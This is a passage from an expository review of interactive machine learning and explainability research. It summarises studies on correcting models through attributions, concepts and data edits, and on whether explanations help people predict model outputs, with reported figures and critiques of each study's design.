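| Concepts behind an answer | "Agar colour" counts towards infection | Penalise reliance on that concept |
| Influential training images | One of them has the wrong label | Correct the label and retrain |

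A mark on a heat map is easy to make but can only identify a region of the image. If the network had relied on the lighting of the leaf instead of its spots, the biologist couldn't have marked the lighting without marking the leaf. She could have rejected lighting as a concept if the model had a concept for it. Unlike an intervention, this feedback changes how the model weighs the concept in future. Influential training images are useful for finding mislabelled data, but they wouldn't have fixed the agar problem, because the labels were correct.

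Rules that describe the whole model cover cases that a user would never have seen one by one. When a program picks the cases, it can also give the user too good an impression of the model. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) call this problem narrative bias in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*. They scattered 25 small clusters of red points among blue ones and trained a model on a few labelled points. The model found some of the red clusters and confidently classified the others as blue. Uncertainty sampling then kept choosing points near the clusters the model had already found. The model got better at those, so a user who saw only these queries would have concluded that it worked everywhere.

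Popordanoska and colleagues propose showing the user a summary of the whole model and letting her choose the next example. This worked well in their test, but the test used a simulated user who knew which part of the summary contained the most mistakes. A real user would have to work that out from a summary that only approximates the model.

### When the attribution misdescribes the network

All feedback on attributions depends on their fidelity, or how accurately they describe what the network does. If an attribution leaves out a spurious feature, the expert won't know to mark it.

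Ross and colleagues joined two unrelated datasets so that each row of a table described both a tumour and a flower. The flower measurements revealed the correct label. When they removed these measurements from the test data, accuracy fell from 92% to 81%, which shows that the network had been using them. In the case they examined, LIME marked only one feature as important, and it came from the tumour data, so an expert relying on LIME's chart would have approved of the network. The input gradients did highlight the flower measurements.

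LIME also relies on random samples, so it can give different explanations of the same prediction. Teso and Kersting ran LIME ten times for each explanation and kept the parts it selected most often. This makes the chart more stable, but it can still be wrong.

Input gradients also have weaknesses. They describe exactly how the network responds to tiny changes in its input, but they can be close to zero when the network is confident, even if a larger change would alter its answer. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) cites research in which attributions gave opposite scores for two inputs that people couldn't tell apart.

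### When the penalty changes only the explanation

Using an unreliable attribution as a training target causes a second problem, because the network can keep the penalty low while still relying on the spurious feature. Suppose a more flexible X-ray model replaces the term 1.5x₂ with 1.5 × tanh(10x₂). This S-shaped curve is almost −1.5 when the word "portable" is absent and almost +1.5 when it is present, so the predictions are the same as before. But the curve is nearly flat at both points, so the gradient and the penalty are close to zero, even though the sick patient with the ordinary X-ray still gets 50%. CAIPI would expose this model because its counterexamples remove the word.

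Ghitu and colleagues keep the penalty but apply it to the largest gradient within some distance of each training example, varying only the marked inputs. In the X-ray model, this would work if the distance were large enough to reach the steep part of the curve. Finding the exact maximum takes too much computing for complex networks, so they tested three approximations. One samples random changes, another searches for a change that produces a large gradient, and the third calculates an upper limit on the gradient.

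They measured accuracy for each group of images and reported the worst group's, which reveals reliance on spurious features better than the overall average does. For example, about half of the harmless skin lesions in one dataset have a coloured patch next to them. A network that treats the patch as a sign that a lesion is harmless can misclassify harmless lesions without one.

| Accuracy on the worst group | No penalty | Original penalty | Best of the three new versions |
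|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with grey squares | 22% | 85% | 95% |
| Skin lesions | 52% | 63% | 78% |
| Plant leaves | 53% | 65% | 82% |

The last column makes the results look somewhat better than they are, since the best version wasn't the same for every dataset. Random sampling did best on skin lesions but badly on leaves, where its average accuracy over all groups was lower than with no penalty. The original penalty also gave erratic results on leaves, with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points between training runs. On skin lesions, it cut the average accuracy from 82% to 73%. Ghitu and colleagues found that this network had become insensitive to the lesion as well as to the patch. Its gradients on the patch were small, as the penalty required, but it had learned little about skin lesions.

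If a penalty corrects the heat map without changing the network's behaviour, people may also trust the network more without good reason. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students a simulated system learning to classify tiny images, in three sessions with the same predictions but different explanations. When the explanations came to highlight the correct pixels, 65% of the students believed that the system had learned the right rule, compared with 35% when there were no explanations and 12% when the explanations stayed wrong.

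In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations and behaviour improve together. They used photographs that a network labelled as male or female, and marked everything outside the person's outline as irrelevant. They then trained 22 corrected versions of the network using CAIPI, the gradient penalty or both.

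In 18 of the 22 versions, the attribution overlapped more with the person than before, but accuracy fell in 20 of the 22. The version with the greatest overlap scored 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.32, while its accuracy fell from 74.6% to 66.1%. Some of that loss may be harmless, because the test photographs probably shared the spurious features. Overlap was a poor guide to bias. The two versions that divided their mistakes most evenly between men and women had the two lowest overlap scores. Satriani and colleagues acknowledge that the outlines include clothes. A network that classified people entirely by their clothes could still have had a high overlap score.

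### Perfect users

Satriani and colleagues took the outlines from the dataset instead of asking anyone to draw them. Teso and Kersting's simulated users likewise made corrections that were always right and complete. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) observes that researchers have rarely studied whether human biases, such as being influenced by the order in which cases appear, make these methods less effective.

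Ghitu and colleagues tested the effect of careless marks by altering the correct marks on the digits and on skin images that contained artificial patches. Marks that were too small did little harm to their method. Marks that were too large did the most harm, because they also penalised parts of the image the network needed. Missing marks mattered less, and marking 20% of the training images could be enough. An expert with limited time is therefore better off marking a few images carefully than many roughly, and leaving a doubtful border unmarked.

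The radiologist also has to find all the spurious features. Ghitu and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues in which reducing a network's reliance on one spurious feature increased its reliance on others, much as inhaler prescriptions could stand in for asthma. If the X-rays from the portable machine are also slightly darker, a network that can no longer use the printed word may use the brightness instead. The heat map would then spread over the whole image, including the lungs, and the radiologist might mistake this for success.

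## Do corrections from real people improve the model?

Unlike simulated users, real people misread explanations, overlook errors and change things that were already right, as some did with the concepts for emails and sparrows. To find out whether their corrections still help, researchers have to let people correct a model and then measure its performance.

### Correcting a classifier word by word

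*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza et al., 2015) describes an approach in which the program explains a prediction and the user corrects the explanation in the same terms. Explanations should be truthful but not overwhelming. Users should be able to undo any correction so they can experiment safely, and the program should always apply the corrections they keep.

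EluciDebug sorts messages into two classes. *No Explainability without Accountability*, by Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, describes how it shows the words that influenced a prediction and the proportion of labelled messages in each class. The user can correct the label or adjust how important a word is for each class. People who used EluciDebug understood the classifier and corrected its mistakes better than people who used a version without explanations or word controls. Because the versions differed in both respects, the comparison can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the controls.

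Smith-Renner and colleagues varied explanations and feedback separately. They asked 178 people to imagine sorting their boss's emails about hockey and baseball with the help of a classifier that had learned from only 16 emails and was right 76.5% of the time. Everyone reviewed its predictions for the same 20 emails, and half of the participants also saw the three words that had influenced each prediction most. Within each half, a third gave no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the label, and a third named the three words they thought should decide it. A second experiment, with 180 people, used a better classifier trained on 200 emails.

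Both classifiers used naive Bayes, a method that compares how often each word appears in the two kinds of email. If "puck" makes up 0.2% of the words in hockey emails and 0.1% in baseball emails, each "puck" counts two to one in favour of hockey. When a participant named a word, Smith-Renner and colleagues raised its weight by 20% for the class the participant chose and lowered it by 20% for the other. If the weights are these frequencies, naming "puck" as a hockey word changes them to 0.24% and 0.08%, so each "puck" counts three to one.

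| Classifier | Accuracy before feedback | After feedback on labels | After feedback on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 16 emails | 76.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| Trained on 200 emails | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

Feedback on words removed about 41% of the weaker classifier's errors and 25% of the stronger one's. Feedback on labels removed 30% and 13%. The difference between the classifiers makes sense, because 20 new labels more than doubled the weaker one's training data but added only a tenth to the stronger one's. But naming three words takes more effort than confirming a label, so the results don't show which is the better use of a person's time.

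Seeing the classifier's words made almost no difference to the accuracy of the corrected models (less than 0.2 percentage points), but it did affect which words people wrote. With the weaker classifier, 28% of the words written by people who had seen its words were already important to the classifier, compared with 21% for people who hadn't. With the stronger classifier, the figures were 52% and 40%.

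This doesn't contradict the EluciDebug result. Smith-Renner and colleagues applied the feedback only after each session had ended, so participants couldn't see what a correction did and try another. They also knew the subject well enough to label 91% of the emails correctly without help. Explanations might be more useful to someone who can make several rounds of corrections, or who doesn't already know which words matter.

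### Edits that make sense one case at a time

Giving users control over the words a classifier relies on can also make it worse. *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (Wu, Weld and Heer, 2019) investigated how people choose features for a model that detects whether a text is positive or negative. The pitfalls in the title are edits that make sense for the text in front of the user but harm the model overall. Smith-Renner and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that feedback can lower a system's performance.

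Suppose a classifier of restaurant reviews treats "small" as a negative word. A user sees that it has labelled a glowing review of a "small, cosy room" negative, so she deletes "small" from the model. This word alone decided the label of 50 out of 1,000 reviews, of which ten praise small rooms and 40 complain about small portions. Without it, the classifier labels all 50 positive, which corrects the first ten and mislabels the other 40. Accuracy falls by three percentage points, but the user sees only an improvement because the review she was reading is one of the ten.

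A fall in accuracy doesn't always mean an edit was wrong, because the test data can have the same flaw as the model, as the pneumonia records did. The restaurant reviews don't have this problem, since new customers will go on complaining about small portions. The user needs to see how her edit affects the other reviews and then decide whether the test is fair.

Rapid updates may even encourage this mistake, because the result people notice first is usually the case they were trying to fix.

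### Changing the training data

Domain experts can also steer a model by changing its training data, for example by leaving out a feature or excluding records that look wrong. *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) studied which explanations help healthcare experts do this, using a system that predicts whether a patient has diabetes. The experts could choose features and set upper and lower limits on their values by hand, or select problems the system had detected and let it correct them. The system then retrained the model.

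Bhattacharya and colleagues compared three versions in a quantitative study with 70 healthcare experts and a qualitative study with 30 others. One version described the training data, showing how each feature was distributed, where it had extreme values, and an overall score for data quality. Another described the model, showing the most important features and the main rules that approximated its predictions. The third included all of this information.

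People with the third version improved the model significantly more than people with either of the others. They also found the task more demanding, but this didn't reduce their trust or understanding. On their own, explanations of the model gave people too little guidance on what to change. For example, a chart can show that blood pressure matters to the predictions without showing that some patients have a recorded blood pressure of zero. Explanations of the data were particularly helpful after people had made changes and wanted to know the effects. However, the combined version also contained the most information, so its advantage could come from the amount of information as well as the mix of explanations.

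In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) gave every participant both kinds of explanation and varied the controls instead. They recruited 74 doctors, nurses, paramedics and other healthcare workers, some still in training, all with experience of treating diabetic patients. Half could only edit the data by hand, while the other half could only review the program's proposed corrections and choose which to apply. Both groups had ten minutes and could retrain the model as often as they liked.

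In the manual group, 84% of participants improved their model's accuracy, compared with 67% in the automated group. The test statistic implies that a randomly chosen person from the manual group did better than one from the automated group about 77% of the time, counting ties as half. Manual control took many more clicks. On average, 71% of the changes people tried by hand improved accuracy, compared with 51% with the automated corrections.

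Medical knowledge may explain the manual group's success, but Bhattacharya and colleagues didn't establish this because they had no group of laypeople using the same sliders. Participants were trying to maximise an accuracy score that they could check after each attempt, and manual controls gave them more settings to try. Some of the improvement could therefore come from trial and error. A model tuned to one set of test patients may do less well on the next, and Bhattacharya and colleagues acknowledge that direct control over data can lead to this kind of overfitting.

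Excluding records also changes which patients the model works well for. With the manual controls in EXMOS, for example, users can remove the records of patients over 80. That might make predictions more accurate for everybody else, but the model would have learned nothing from the oldest patients, so the hospital would have to avoid using it for them. As with the edit for patients over 100, average accuracy could hide the problem.

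Some participants in the manual group worried about damaging medical data, and others became sceptical when their changes made the model worse. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest letting experts approve each other's edits and return to earlier versions, which is the principle of reversibility from explanatory debugging. They also recommend combining manual and automated corrections, though they haven't tested this.

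### Teaching soccer tactics by demonstration

In *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2025), people taught a model from the beginning, whereas the experts in the studies above corrected an existing one. The 20 participants had played soccer competitively but had no programming background. Each wore a headset that placed virtual players on a real lawn and acted out a tactic while explaining it aloud. In one tactic, the player draws a defender to the side, then passes to a teammate if the defender follows or shoots if the defender doesn't.

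An AI model that processes both language and images turned each demonstration into a program. Participants saw the program as a flow diagram, with actions as boxes and conditions as arrows, but never saw the code. They also watched an avatar perform the tactic while explaining its moves. They could correct the program by pointing to part of the diagram or the field and saying what should change. Each person had at most one chance to correct the diagram and one to correct the performance.

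Kim and colleagues measured the programs' correctness and completeness. For correctness, participants watched the avatar and scored it against a list of requirements. For completeness, participants sketched the diagram they had intended, and Kim and colleagues calculated what percentage of its boxes and arrows appeared in the program's diagram. Unnecessary parts don't lower the completeness score, although a quarter of the participants complained that complex diagrams were hard to interpret and often contained redundant parts.

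Before corrections, the programs averaged 70% for correctness and 77% for completeness. After corrections, completeness rose by an average of 16.7 percentage points among the 12 people in that analysis (p = 0.03). Correctness rose by 6.9 points among 18 people, which was not significant (p = 0.10). The evidence for completeness is weaker than it looks, because Kim and colleagues tested only for an improvement. A test that allowed for a change in either direction would have given a p-value of about 0.06. Participants also sketched their intended diagrams after seeing the program's versions, which could have influenced what they drew. The study also had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much the programs would have changed if the AI model had tried again without corrections.

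Seven of the 20 participants improved neither score. In four cases, the program got stuck waiting for a condition that never came true, and it didn't show the user which one. Two people wanted the avatar to run in a curve, but the system's building blocks allowed only direct paths. In two cases, the AI model deleted parts of the tactic that it should have kept. One of those participants had ended the feedback with "Okay, we can stop here", and the AI model cut the program short.

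The system caused most of these failures, but the quality of the teaching also mattered. Ten participants had an initial program that scored above 80% on at least one measure. Nine of them had explained the purpose of their actions, and seven had said what to do if the situation turned out differently. If someone only demonstrates a pass, the program has to infer when passing is a good idea.

### Telling an image classifier where to look

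In these studies, the corrections changed the model or the program. A person can also steer a model for a single case, as with interventions on concepts. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always improve accuracy*. They used a bird classifier that divides a photograph into a grid of 49 squares and compares patches of it with patches of training images. In one example, the classifier mistook a cardinal for a summer tanager when it used only patches from the bird's body, but got the answer right when a user added the beak.

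Eighteen people with expertise in machine learning, mostly master's and doctoral students, made 1,400 decisions about whether to accept the classifier's original answer. Half of those answers were wrong, so guessing would have been right about half the time. In some sessions participants saw a fixed explanation. In others they could also choose the squares, see the new prediction and try again, which they did about twice per photograph.

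| Original answer | Fixed explanation | Choosing the squares |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 85.2% | 86.8% |
| Wrong | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| All photographs | 72.7% | 73.6% |

Giving people this control made no significant difference to how often they judged the answer correctly. When they chose squares and the classifier still gave the same wrong answer, they rejected it only 53% of the time, perhaps because they took the repeated answer as confirmation. When their choice led the classifier to the right answer, they rejected the original one 65% of the time, so they often failed to recognize the error even after correcting it.

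Nguyen and colleagues suggest that there was little to correct, because the birds were large and central and the classifier usually focused on a reasonable part of the image. Its other weaknesses remained wherever people directed its focus. The participants may also have lacked the relevant expertise, since people who know how explanations work don't necessarily know which part of a bird distinguishes two similar species. The result is a good reason not to assume that interaction helps, but it provides little evidence about bird experts or about corrections that retrain the classifier.

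### How accurate is the feedback?

Feedback can also be flawed before it reaches a model. Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw a system's correct answers first tended to rely on it too much, while people who saw its errors first underestimated it. If the order of examples similarly affects corrections, programs that choose which examples users see could make their feedback worse.

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* studied corrections from 713 people in two experiments. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly marked where a classifier had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. During the experiment, the boxes became more accurate for some participants, became less accurate for others, and stayed equally accurate for the rest. The classifier was fictitious, so the experiments measured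 the participants' feedback but did not train a model on it.

The order in which participants saw accurate and inaccurate boxes hardly mattered. In the first experiment, where the accuracy of the boxes changed within one session, participants' final boxes covered an average of 75% or 76% of the face in all three groups. In the second, where accuracy changed between sessions, the average was 78% in every group. People who saw many errors early were slightly less inclined to agree with wrong boxes on difficult images, but they rated the classifier's accuracy and trustworthiness the same as everyone else did.

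The difficulty of the image mattered far more. In the first experiment, participants covered 88% of the face on easy images and 62% on difficult ones. Even when the box on a difficult image was already correctly placed, their final boxes overlapped with it by only 67% on average, so people often moved a correct box away from the face. A program that treats every correction as true would learn from these mistakes. It would do better to let people say that they can't tell, or to ask several people about the same image. The six-second limit and heavy blurring probably made errors more common than they would be among radiologists with time to look, but medical images can be ambiguous too.

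### Satisfied users and better models

People's opinions of a system are a poor guide to whether their corrections improved it. In the soccer study, 18 of the 20 participants said correcting the program was easy, although seven had failed to improve it on either measure. In the 2025 diabetes study, trust didn't change significantly in either group, and it didn't correlate significantly with the accuracy of people's final models.

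That study also had mixed results for understanding. On questions testing their understanding of the system, the manual group improved significantly and the automated group didn't, but the difference between their improvements wasn't significant (p = 0.68). Bhattacharya and colleagues also report no significant difference in how much people felt their understanding had grown (p = 0.09). But their test statistic, U = 263, would be highly significant with 37 people in each group, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

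Smith-Renner and colleagues looked at satisfaction most closely. With the weaker email classifier, people who saw explanations were more frustrated, trusted it less and were less willing to use it. Being able to give feedback reduced frustration and increased both trust and willingness to use the classifier. The worst experience was seeing explanations without being able to give feedback. Smith-Renner and colleagues had expected the frustration to come mainly from being unable to fix visible errors, but participants' comments pointed more to the errors themselves, since the highlighted words made it obvious how poor the classifier was. Losing trust in a classifier that is wrong a quarter of the time is reasonable, so an explanation that lowers satisfaction may still have worked as intended.

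The stronger classifier caused little frustration in any condition. But people who had to name important words without seeing an explanation trusted it less than people who got no explanation and gave no feedback. Those words still improved the classifier more than labels did, so a developer who compared the two kinds of feedback only by how much users trusted the classifier could have dropped the more useful one.

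Many participants also misunderstood how the classifier learned. Of those who gave no feedback on the weaker classifier, 53% expected it to correctly classify an email it had previously got wrong. Some thought it learned from its own mistakes, and one person in the second experiment attributed this to the machine gaining consciousness. Someone who believes a classifier corrects itself has little reason to report its errors, and may trust its later predictions more without justification.

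In her doctoral dissertation, *Designing for the Human in the Loop*, Renner (2020) extended this work to topic models, which group documents by the words they share. She compared three methods that differed in how quickly they updated the model, how closely they followed the user's instructions and how much else they changed. People disliked slow updates most, followed by updates that ignored their instructions. They disagreed about unexpected changes, which some enjoyed because they revealed something interesting. Fast updates that follow instructions may keep people using a tool, but the three methods didn't differ significantly in how much they improved the topics.

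### When is feedback worth collecting?

The clearest gains came when people supplied information that the model lacked and that applied to many cases. Reviewing twenty emails helped a classifier trained on 16 emails far more than one trained on 200, and healthcare workers improved a model whose records had visible faults. Correcting where a bird classifier focused, one photograph at a time, added little, partly because it usually focused on the bird already. Feedback should therefore help most when a model is new, or after it moves to a hospital whose patients differ from those in the training data.

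The case for domain experts is less certain than these results might suggest, because none of the studies compared experts with laypeople on the same corrections. Ordinary email users did well because they were familiar with the subject. A person needs enough knowledge to recognise an error and to say when the correction applies. The soccer players who explained the purpose of a move and its alternatives gave the program more useful information than those who only showed the move.

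A general correction can also do widespread harm, so it makes sense to test each edit on cases the person who made it hasn't seen, report the results separately for the groups it affects, and keep the previous version of the model. The final test should use cases that weren't used to choose the edits. Otherwise, people who retrain a model until its score rises may only have found settings that suit the test.

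## Do explanations help people predict what a model will do?

Some of the people who sorted emails expected the classifier to learn from its own mistakes, so they were wrong about what it would do next. A good explanation should prevent this, but checking whether it does requires a way to measure what a person understands.

### Measuring understanding

Forward simulation is a common test in which the nurse predicts the readmission model's output for a patient, usually with the help of an explanation. Her answer is right if it matches the model's output, even if the model is wrong about the patient. In counterfactual simulation, she also sees the output and has to say what would change it. For the 70-year-old with a 35% risk, she might have to find the change that lowers it to 20%, which is living with someone. Alternatively, the researcher might pick a change and ask her to predict the new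 risk.

Researchers can instead give a doctor a case that the model gets badly wrong and see whether she overrides it, but this doesn't only test whether she understands the model. She might reject an absurd prediction because she knows medicine, even if she has no idea why the model made it. She might also predict the model's mistake perfectly and agree with it. The easiest method is to ask her whether she understands the model, but that only measures whether she thinks she does.

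Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend checking how much explanations written by people would help on the same task. Human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task, such as forward simulation. Laypeople can often do this task, so the study costs less and can include many more participants. In functionally-grounded evaluation, the researcher calculates a proxy for interpretability without human participants. One such proxy is sparsity, which usually means how few features a model uses.

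On this view, proxies are most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the proxies track something useful. Without such experiments, researchers rely on the notion that "you'll know it when you see it". Most of the experiments below are human-grounded, as was Kim's recipe test.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) tested the common belief that a model is easier to understand and use if it has few features and people can see how it works. Its four experiments, published in final form in 2021, included 3,800 laypeople recruited online.

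Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a model that predicted price as a weighted sum of features. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, adding $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Another kept those weights and added six more features. Some participants could see the weights, while others saw only the prediction. Because everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two versions gave the same rounded price for every apartment but one, differences in people's answers came from how the model looked.

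In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve more. For each of the twelve, the four groups with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. A fifth group had no model.

People who could see the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions significantly better than the other groups did, since they could do the sum themselves. But people who could see all the weights of the eight-feature model guessed worst. A specialist would call both models interpretable, but participants with the longer one saw a screen full of numbers. One of its weights was also puzzling because it lowered the price for each additional room (to make up for rooms already counted as bedrooms or bathrooms).

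Being able to predict the model didn't lead people to use it better. On the ten ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model. Those who saw the two weights followed their model's predictions no more closely than those with the hidden eight-feature model (p = 0.5), although they reported slightly more confidence in it. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so it could have missed a smaller one.

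The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers invented one of them, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, far more than they were likely to be worth. All four groups with a model gave higher prices than people without one. Those who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than those who couldn't (p = 0.003), even though the cause of the mistake was on their screen. For the other apartment, which had two bathrooms, seeing the weights made no significant difference to how far people moved from the prediction.

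A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results, so New York's high prices weren't to blame. In the third, about 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they saw any model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then measured how far each person moved towards the prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |prediction − first estimate|

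Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. People gave similar weight to the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one, and calling the hidden model a "human expert" made no significant difference. This time, people who saw the model's own weights were also no worse at correcting its mistakes.

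There were two possible reasons for the change. Visible weights might overload people, so that they overlook an odd apartment unless they have already studied it. Or people might have anchored on their guess of the model's prediction, which stayed on the screen in the first two experiments while they set their own price. People who couldn't see the weights had guessed too low, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout. If they anchored on that guess, misunderstanding the model helped them reach a better price.

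The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step and warned half of them when an apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights still corrected the model less than people who didn't, so anchoring on their own guesses can't be the whole explanation. With the warning, the two groups gave practically the same answers for the 726-square-foot apartment (p = 0.996). For an even more unusual 350-square-foot apartment, people who saw the weights still corrected the model a little less, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The results fit the overload explanation, though the experiment didn't measure what people noticed. Seeing a formula might also make people more willing to accept its answer.

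Readable models can still help people find flaws, as in the pneumonia case, where a readable rule exposed a dangerous mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used their own model's weights in the same way. They chose apartments with too many bathrooms because they could see that the model would overvalue them. They had time to look for a flaw, whereas their participants were pricing one apartment after another. The researchers therefore don't advise against transparency. One of their suggestions, which they haven't tested, is to hide a model's workings until the user asks for them. A hospital could give the full formula to the people who check the model and let the nurse open it when a prediction looks odd.

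### Heat maps that point to the wrong place

The weights in the apartment model were the ones it used, but post-hoc explanations can be wrong. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such errors affect people's ability to predict what a model will do.

One study used irregular curves of 200 points, each with an added peak or valley 30 points wide. A simulated AI labelled a curve A if it had the added peak and B if it had the added valley. Other bumps in the curve were about as large, so people couldn't easily tell which one decided the label. Depending on the group, a heat map covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the added peak or valley, and the rest of the highlighting fell on the curve next to it. The 200 participants, all with university degrees, predicted the labels of 20 curves with feedback after each one, then another 20 without feedback.

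| Correctness of the heat map | Average accuracy without feedback | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. During training, only the group with fully correct heat maps rose clearly above that, by the seventh curve. By the test, the group with 85% correct heat maps was also clearly above 50%, as its scores imply a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 68%. Its results varied too much to show whether 85% correctness is worse than 100%. Accuracy was clearly lower when heat maps were 70% correct, but reducing correctness to 55% made little further difference, presumably because most people were already scoring close to 50%.

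The averages hide a split between people. Of the 51 people with perfect heat maps, 23 predicted at least 80% of the labels correctly, while many of the others did little better than chance. Nobody scored above 75% in the groups whose heat maps were 70% or 55% correct. Poor explanations therefore mainly reduced the number of people who became good at predicting the AI. Each group trained and took the test with heat maps of the same quality, so it isn't clear whether the errors stopped people from learning the rule or from applying it. There was also no group without heat maps, so we don't know whether a 55% correct explanation is worse than none.

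People who could predict the AI often couldn't say how it worked. Of the 23 high scorers with perfect heat maps, 12 described the peaks and valleys, nine described something else, and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned a rule they couldn't put into words, as the curves were abstract and the answers short. A nurse in that position could predict the readmission model's output but would struggle to say which part of the model to change.

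### Reading the answer off the chart

Baer and colleagues' heat maps showed where to look but not whether the answer was A or B. Many attribution charts come much closer to revealing the answer. LIME and SHAP, another common attribution method, calculate their scores from a prediction the model has already made. Suppose a chart shows that a wine's alcohol content counts 0.9 towards "type 2" and its vinegar taint counts 0.5 towards "type 1". A person can answer "type 2" by comparing the bars, without knowing anything about wine or the model.

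In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied how people reason with such charts. They first asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting an AI's labels for cases with five features. Everyone who saw attributions eventually added up the bars, often only the longest ones. Other sessions used importance scores, which showed how strongly a feature supported the AI's prediction but not which label it favoured. Some people used earlier cases to work out which label each feature favoured and then added the scores, while others recalled cases with similar values for the most important features. A few looked for patterns in the scores and ignored the features' values, which is a mistake because a feature's importance depends on its value. Some found the scores confusing and went back to watching a few features that seemed to matter in general, as people without explanations did.

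In a larger online study, 335 participants predicted an AI's labels for people's incomes, forest types or wine quality. After ten practice cases, they took one test with the explanation on the screen and one without it, then repeated the whole procedure.

| Practice and test | Income | Forest | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations at any point | 68% | 58% | 61% |
| Importance scores, shown in the test | 80% | 62% | 65% |
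| Importance scores, hidden in the test | 74% | 59% | 69% |
| Attributions, shown in the test | 86% | 95% | 84% |
| Attributions, hidden in the test | 80% | 57% | 67% |

The problem is clearest in the forest column, where people predicted the AI almost perfectly with attributions on the screen but did no better without them than people who had never seen an explanation. Bin Rawshan and colleagues report that people kept some of what they had learned, but only one of the six relevant comparisons was significant (importance scores for wine). Some real learning may have gone undetected, because the planned assignment put only about 16 people per dataset in the group without explanations.

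To infer what people did once the bars disappeared, Bin Rawshan and colleagues simulated their memory. In the basic version, a person recalls earlier cases and gives each one the weight

e^(−αd) / √t

where d is how much the old case differs from the new one, t is the time since the person saw it, and α sets how quickly differences reduce the weight. A case from four times as long ago counts half as much. The chance of answering "type 2" is the share of the total weight that belongs to type 2 cases, and cases that have faded too far drop out altogether. Other versions add the reasoning that students had described, such as estimating each feature's direction from memory and then summing.

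Bin Rawshan and colleagues then checked which version best matched each person's answers. Without the attribution charts, only 32% to 65% of sessions, depending on the dataset, still fitted the adding strategy. In the rest, people seemed to rely instead on a few familiar features. The researchers inferred these strategies from the answers, and random guessing best matched about 14% of participants.

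What the nurse remembers matters because she needs to understand the model when she has no chart to read, for instance to judge which future patients it is likely to get wrong. When she has the chart, she normally has the prediction as well and doesn't need to work it out.

### Feeling that you understand

People's own reports are a poor guide to whether they can predict a model. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 59% of people with fully correct heat maps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 40% of those with 70% correct heat maps and 37% of those with 55% correct ones. Yet few people in those last two groups could name the rule, and their average accuracy was close to chance. People's ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with their accuracy when the heat maps were fully correct, but most of the correlations were close to zero at the other levels.

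A misleading explanation can still make sense. If a heat map highlights the wrong part of a curve, a person can study that part carefully and form a coherent idea of a feature the AI doesn't use. People can also easily mistake following an explanation for understanding the model. Someone who adds up the bars for a forest and gets nearly every answer right has good reason to feel competent until the bars are removed. People seldom discover this mistake in ordinary use, because the model shows its output without their having to predict it first. These causes are plausible, but the experiments didn't test them separately.

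Letting people explore an explanation might give them a more realistic idea of what they know. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried this with 24 people, using mock-up explanations for a bird classifier. The explanations were heat maps, concepts and prototypes, and each type had a static version and three interactive ones. People could filter out less important details, hover over the explanation to match bird parts with their names, or edit the bird (for example, its wing colour) and see how the prediction and explanation changed.

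Participants significantly preferred the hovering labels to both the static and the editing versions. Twenty of the 24 said editing helped them understand the model's reasoning in general, but half found it overwhelming, because six parts with two options each made 64 possible birds. Participants usually changed one part, then changed it back before trying another. Six used the edits to clear up a misunderstanding of the static explanation.

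Participants' ratings of how well they understood the model didn't differ significantly between the four versions. Panigrahi and colleagues asked people to identify the most and least important parts of each bird, but not to predict what an edit would do before they made it. The study therefore can't show whether exploring improved their understanding. The researchers also warn that people might keep editing until the explanation agrees with what they already believed.

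### Can a proxy replace the people?

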